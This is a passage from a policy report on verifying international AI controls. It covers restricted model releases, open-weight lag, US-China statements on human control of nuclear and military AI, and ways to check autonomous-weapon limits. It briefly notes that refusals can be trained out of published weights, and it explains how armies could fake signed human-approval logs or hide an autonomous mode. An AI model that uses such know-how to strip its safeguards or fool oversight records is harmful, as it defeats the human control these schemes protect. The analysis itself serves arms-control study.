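If the safeguards are in separate software, the public and restricted versions of a model share the same weights and cryptographic hash. An inspector who found that hash on a server would know which model was there but not which requests it would answer. A certificate would therefore also have to cover the filters and the list of users, both of which a company can change in minutes.

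The inspectors would therefore need to be inside the company, or at least have a permanent connection to its systems. Firms that signed the Paris Call took a small step in this direction by promising to allow some independent testing. But allowing tests before a model's release is a much smaller concession than showing a foreign official a list of a company's most trusted customers, which may include intelligence agencies. A government might accept inspectors at the data centre and still refuse to let them see that list.

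### Weights that leave every zone

All of these controls depend on the developer keeping the weights private. Once anyone publishes them, a user in any country can download the model, run it without logs and remove its refusals with a little further training. Nobody can recall the copies that users have already downloaded.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best models with published weights were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that holds, a developer that restricts a new model to trusted users has roughly four months before anyone can get a similar one. Even if the restriction stays in force after that, it mainly affects people who would have obeyed it anyway.

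The Diffusion Rule gave exporters 120 days before they had to comply with most of its provisions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. If open models trail closed ones by four months, a closed model released on the day the rule was published would have had an open equivalent at about the time exporters had to start complying with the control on its weights.

In cyber security, a four-month delay can still be worth having. IFP's estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every five months implies that the restricted model is ahead of the open one by a factor of

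$$2^{4/5} \approx 1.7$$

IFP thinks Chinese models trail American ones by eight months, which makes the factor about 3. Trusted testers can use that lead to repair software before attackers have an equally good tool. The delay helps less in biology, because the factories and stockpiles that defenders need take years to build.

The average lag of open models may also be wrong for a particular high-risk field. If developers remove pathogen data from the training set of open models, those models could be years behind in that area of biology, at least until someone trains them on the missing data. In other fields, open models may have already caught up.

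Limits on chips could lengthen the lag. Many Chinese AI developers train on computing capacity they rent abroad, and some publish their weights. If the November rule works, they may need more time to match the next American model. They may also switch to Chinese chips or stop publishing for commercial reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell which of these factors had changed the lag.

Someone who steals a model does not have to wait four months, and the developer may never notice the theft. The risk of theft was one reason the Diffusion Rule set security conditions for approved data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that countries that make advanced chips require hardware features that make models harder to steal. Such features take time to develop and would offer little protection until most of the world's data centres had them.

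An agreement that limits access for longer than a few months would therefore also have to limit the publication of model weights, and bind every country with a developer close to the frontier. Publication is very easy to detect, because the developer announces it and anyone can download the weights to check. But by then the violation can't be undone, so inspectors would have to test models before their developers published them, including models from companies that regard open weights as their main advantage over American rivals.

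## Autonomy limited by human control: nuclear command and autonomous weapons

Export controls and restricted releases limit who gets an AI system. A state that already has one can still accept a limit on how much the system decides without human involvement. The American and Chinese governments have described two understandings of this kind, one about nuclear weapons and one about military decisions in general. Governments at the United Nations have spent more than a decade discussing rules for weapons that choose their own targets, but they have not agreed on a binding limit or a way to verify one.

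### Two statements by Washington and Beijing

After President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House said that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the point.

The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings on which a leader would base it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A government could replace Petrov with an AI model, keep a person to give the launch order, and still claim to have honoured the statement. The United States made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all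 actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision, which would include Petrov's job.

The two countries did little to build on the statement until 2026, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* notes. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a broader rule, and he gave two versions of it in one sentence. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

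These are very different limits. Many warships carry automatic guns that have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. If the guns' software counts as AI, the first version would forbid them to fire without a person's approval, while the second would probably allow it.

The Chinese account is vaguer. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), both cite Xinhua for this. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech outlet Volný, says the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting mentions no specific limits on military systems.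 The accounts don't contradict each other, but only the American one includes the military rule. VOA found no written statement of the rule, so Beijing could later say truthfully that it had never published such a promise.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major action, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance. Volný asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. If one officer approves an operation in the morning and 400 drones then pick their own targets all day, a human has approved the operation but none of the individual strikes. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI after the trip, without saying what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump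 touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on an AI system's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. A person would still make the final decision, but might no longer question what the system recommended.

No arrangement to verify either understanding is known. For the nuclear one, inspectors would need access to the warning and command systems that nuclear powers guard most closely, and those systems can stay hidden for a long time. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. By most accounts, if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, Perimeter would give a small crew in a bunker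 the authority to launch. It became widely known in the West only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### Ban some weapons and regulate the rest

The UN talks concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms.

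Most proposals have two tiers. States would ban some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that directly target people, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). For the rest, its 2021 position on autonomous weapons proposes a combination of limits:

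- on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars
- on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale
- on situations of use, for example only where no civilians are present

It would also require a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. The second and third limits are zone limits like those in the Sinai, except that a commander draws a new zone for each attack.

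Time and area matter because a weapon that searches for longer meets more things it could mistake for a target. Take a drone that hunts for military trucks and destroys itself when it hits one. Suppose it flies at 100 km/h, its camera covers a strip half a kilometre wide, the area has 0.4 civilian trucks per square kilometre, and the drone mistakes 1% of them for military ones. In half an hour it searches 25 square kilometres and sees 10 civilian trucks. In six hours it sees 120. If it finds no real target first, the chance that it attacks a civilian truck is

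$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\% \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 70\%$$

The numbers are invented, and the drone's software is the same in both cases. A commander who sends the drone over open sea, where there are no trucks, brings the risk close to zero without improving the software.

Governments have accepted some limits on autonomous weapons in principle. The 2023 report of the UN expert group on these weapons said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. But it left each state to decide when that was necessary and what the limits should be. A draft text from May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which also leaves much of the decision to the army using the weapon.

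The latest text, the group's final report for the November 2026 review conference, sets out "elements for an instrument". Campaigners hoped these would become the basis for a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). A News reports that the experts reached consensus on the elements but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

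The conference did not decide this either. In the early hours of 21 November, the parties gave the experts two more years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The parties therefore agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes the Associated Press. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol.

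About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention's existing rules, according to A News.

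The two-tier structure also obscures a disagreement about where the first tier ends. In 2022, China told the expert group that an unacceptable autonomous weapon has five features: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would not cover a drone that an operator can stop. The Red Cross would ban the same drone if it targeted people.

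### One vehicle, two modes

Even if the parties agreed on a definition, an inspector would struggle to apply it to a particular weapon. A drone under human supervision and an autonomous one can have the same camera, processor, radio and warhead. In supervised mode, the software finds a target, sends the image to an operator and waits for approval, whereas in autonomous mode it proceeds without approval. An engineer may be able to switch modes by changing a single setting, and an army could switch a thousand drones overnight with a software update.

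Armies have a strong reason to install the autonomous mode even if they prefer not to use it, because jamming the radio link makes a supervised drone useless but doesn't stop an autonomous one. An inspector who found the autonomous software on board would therefore learn that the army had prepared for jamming, but not whether it had ever let the drones attack on their own.

The outcome of an attack reveals little more about human control, because the damage looks the same with or without it. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which the panel said could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish whether any Kargu-2 had done so, and the manufacturer, STM, said that the drone attacks only when an operator presses the button. In 2026, A News noted that public information often does not establish how far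 people were involved in an attack.

### A signed record of each attack

Inspectors cannot tell from a weapon whether it is under human control. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), by two physicists who campaign for limits on military robots, proposes that states keep a sealed record of the human commands behind every attack as evidence of human control. Cryptography would prevent anyone from rewriting the record later, and states would produce it if someone questioned the attack.

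The following engagement, with invented details, shows how such a log could work.

1. At 14:02:10, a drone's camera finds a truck and sends the image to the control station.
2. At 14:02:18, the operator approves an attack. The station combines the image, the operator's identity, the drone's serial number, the time and the command into one record, and signs it with a secret key kept in sealed hardware.
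3. At 14:02:30, the drone's missile hits the truck.
4. At 14:10, the station sends a hash of the record to a treaty organisation. The army keeps the record itself, so the organisation learns nothing about the target or the camera.

Three weeks later, a neighbouring government claims that the drone killed civilians with no human involved. The treaty organisation asks for the record and recomputes the hash. If the army has altered one pixel or changed the approval time by a second, the new hash won't match the one it sent on the day of the strike. Inspectors can also compare the image with the wreckage and interview the operator.

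A matching hash proves that the record existed by 14:10 and has not changed since, but not that the operator approved the attack at 14:02:18, because the army controls the station's clock. The drone could have attacked without approval, and software could have written the approval in the following seven and a half minutes. Requiring the army to deposit the hash before the missile is fired would prevent this, but it would also warn an outside organisation of the attack. The station could avoid giving that warning by sending a hash every few seconds all day, whether or not anything had happened.

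Even then, a program could have given the approval, because the signature shows which key was used but not whether a person used it. Video of the operator at the controls would help, although a state that controls both the camera and the station could fake that too.

| Question about the attack | What a matching record can establish |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the record since the army deposited the hash? | Almost certainly not |
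| Did the approval come before the attack? | Only if the army deposited the hash first |
| Did a person give the approval? | No, though video makes faking it harder |
| Did that person think about it? | No, though the time taken is a clue |
| Would the drone have waited without approval? | No |
| Did the army carry out other attacks without a record? | No |

Decision times are more informative across many attacks than in a single case like the example, where the operator looked at the image for eight seconds. If a log shows that one operator approved 60 attacks in two minutes, each approval took two seconds on average, and the operator did little more than tap a key. A treaty could set a minimum time per decision. An army could evade this minimum by adding a delay to each automatic approval, but it would lose some of the speed that made automation attractive.

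The scheme is strongest where a record is missing. The treaty could include a counting rule that treats any attack without a valid record as autonomous. If investigators recovered a drone's serial number from the wreckage and the army could produce no record for that attack that matched a deposited hash, they wouldn't have to prove that the drone acted alone. The army would bear the burden of proof, as the owner did with bombers under SALT II. This works only if someone finds the wreckage and can tell whose drone it was. An army whose station was destroyed in the fighting would also be counted as a violator, even if it had followed the rules.

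A log could also support the Red Cross limits. Before an army launches a weapon that may choose its own targets, the operator could sign an entry stating the permitted area, end time and type of target. Investigators would later check the explosion against those bounds. Villagers, journalists and satellite images can help establish the place and time, so a breach of the area or time limit would be much easier to show than a lack of human judgement. But an army could sign very wide bounds, so the treaty would have to cap them.

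Armies would probably resist any of this during a war, because the record shows how well the camera sees and how operators work, which would be useful to an enemy. The check also comes after the attack, so its value depends on whether fear of a later investigation restrains anyone at the time.

### Batteries, banned types and exercises

Governments could instead regulate the physical characteristics of weapons that use AI, such as size or payload, which inspectors can observe more easily than software. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) suggest this in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

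For example, a drone whose battery lasts only 20 minutes cannot search for six hours, whatever its software does. The battery also limits how much area the drone can cover at a given speed. Inspectors could check the battery by weighing it. An army could fit bigger batteries later, but making, storing and installing thousands of them would take longer than a software update and be easier to notice. However, a battery limit would also restrict drones that a person controls throughout the flight.

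Limits on whole types of weapon have the same problem in a stronger form. A counting rule that treated every armed drone with a camera and a capable processor as autonomous would be easy to apply, but few armies would accept it because it would cover a large share of the drones they now fly under human control. A narrower rule could ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft and uncrewed submarines. It would support the 2024 statement, and inspectors could check it partly by looking for a cockpit or crew quarters. It would also affect fewer programmes, though one of them is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia has been developing. Ordinary missiles would need an exemption because they have never carried a crew.

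Observed exercises could show how a weapon behaves. European states already invite foreign observers to large manoeuvres under the Vienna Document, a set of military confidence-building rules. Observers of a drone exercise could ask the host to cut the radio link while a dummy target is in view. A supervised drone should then circle, land or fly home, while an autonomous one may attack. If 50 drones fly home, the army has shown that it has software that waits for a human command before attacking. But it could have tested the forbidden mode in a simulator, and could load that software the same evening.

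These checks cover different weaknesses: battery limits restrict what a hidden autonomous mode could do, exercises show that a permitted mode exists, and logs help investigators after something has gone wrong. Together they would make a violation riskier, but a government still could not use them to learn what software its rival's drones will run when a war starts.

### What makes a limit workable

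Scharre and Lamberth use past arms control to work out what AI agreements would need, which is that states want a limit and that the limit is feasible. States want a limit when a weapon's military value is low compared with how horrible or destabilising they think it is. A limit is feasible when the line is clear, states can tell whether others are complying, and not too many states have to take part. The table applies these conditions to the two limits discussed here.

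| Condition | No AI may decide to launch nuclear weapons | No weapon may choose its own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Probably, since leaders want to keep this power | No, because such weapons can work despite jamming |
| Seen as horrible or destabilising | Yes | Yes for attacks on people, disputed for attacks on tanks |
| Clear line | Fairly clear for the launch order, unclear for warnings | Unclear |
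| Compliance visible to others | Hardly at all | Hardly, except sometimes after an attack |
| Few states needed | Nine | Dozens |

The nuclear limit does better on almost every condition except visibility. That may be why the United States and China could agree on it in one sentence, while the UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade.

Scharre and Lamberth also think simple bans have a better record than complicated rules, because everyone can recognise a violation. This is a problem for the Red Cross limits, which are more complicated than a ban on attacking people. If a rule allows a weapon to attack radars for up to 30 minutes within a certain area, states can argue over the target, the time and the area. Such a rule might still prevent more harm than a ban that the main military powers reject.

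The Oxford researchers Harack, Trager and colleagues also have doubts about detailed rules for mobile devices. A data centre stays in one place and has power and space for monitoring equipment, but a drone has to be light and hard to find. The enemy may capture it with the monitoring device still inside, and a successful attack may destroy both. A monitor that reported a drone's position and software to a foreign inspector would also give an enemy the information needed to target it.

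The two analyses are more compatible than they appear. Scharre and Lamberth look for limits that governments can observe without inspecting a weapon's software, and the problems raised in the Oxford report apply mainly to rules that require inspecting it. Monitoring large data centres might still help with part of the problem, since developers train some military models there. But a model that recognises trucks can be small enough to train on a few chips, so a limit on training compute would hardly affect it.

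### Norms that nobody inspects

Some people argue that an unverifiable promise is still worth having. A rule gives officers and military lawyers a reason to refuse an illegal order or reject a new weapon before an army buys it. Other governments can criticize a violator for breaking a rule it accepted, and later negotiators can add checks to a rule that already exists. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It does not provide for inspectors, and no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since.

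Those who doubt such promises can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which also has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, joined it and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Armies gave up blinding lasers easily because they had other ways to disable an enemy, but an army whose drones fail when jammed has much more to gain from breaking its word. A false sense of security could make matters worse if the states that keep the promise stop preparing for those that don't.

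A government would probably want to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions even if its rival did not. A US president who keeps control of the launch order lowers the risk that a software error starts a nuclear war, whatever China does. The 2024 statement can therefore do some good without inspectors, although it would do more if each side explained how it keeps people in charge of attack warnings as well as the launch. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might weigh the risks differently, as the Soviet Union's did when it built Perimeter.

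An army that waits for human approval before each drone attack may lose its drones, and then the battle, if its opponent doesn't wait. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might survive without inspectors, because armies also have reason to fear such weapons in the hands of criminals and insurgents. States would need much better evidence that the other side was keeping a promise never to attack a tank without a human decision.
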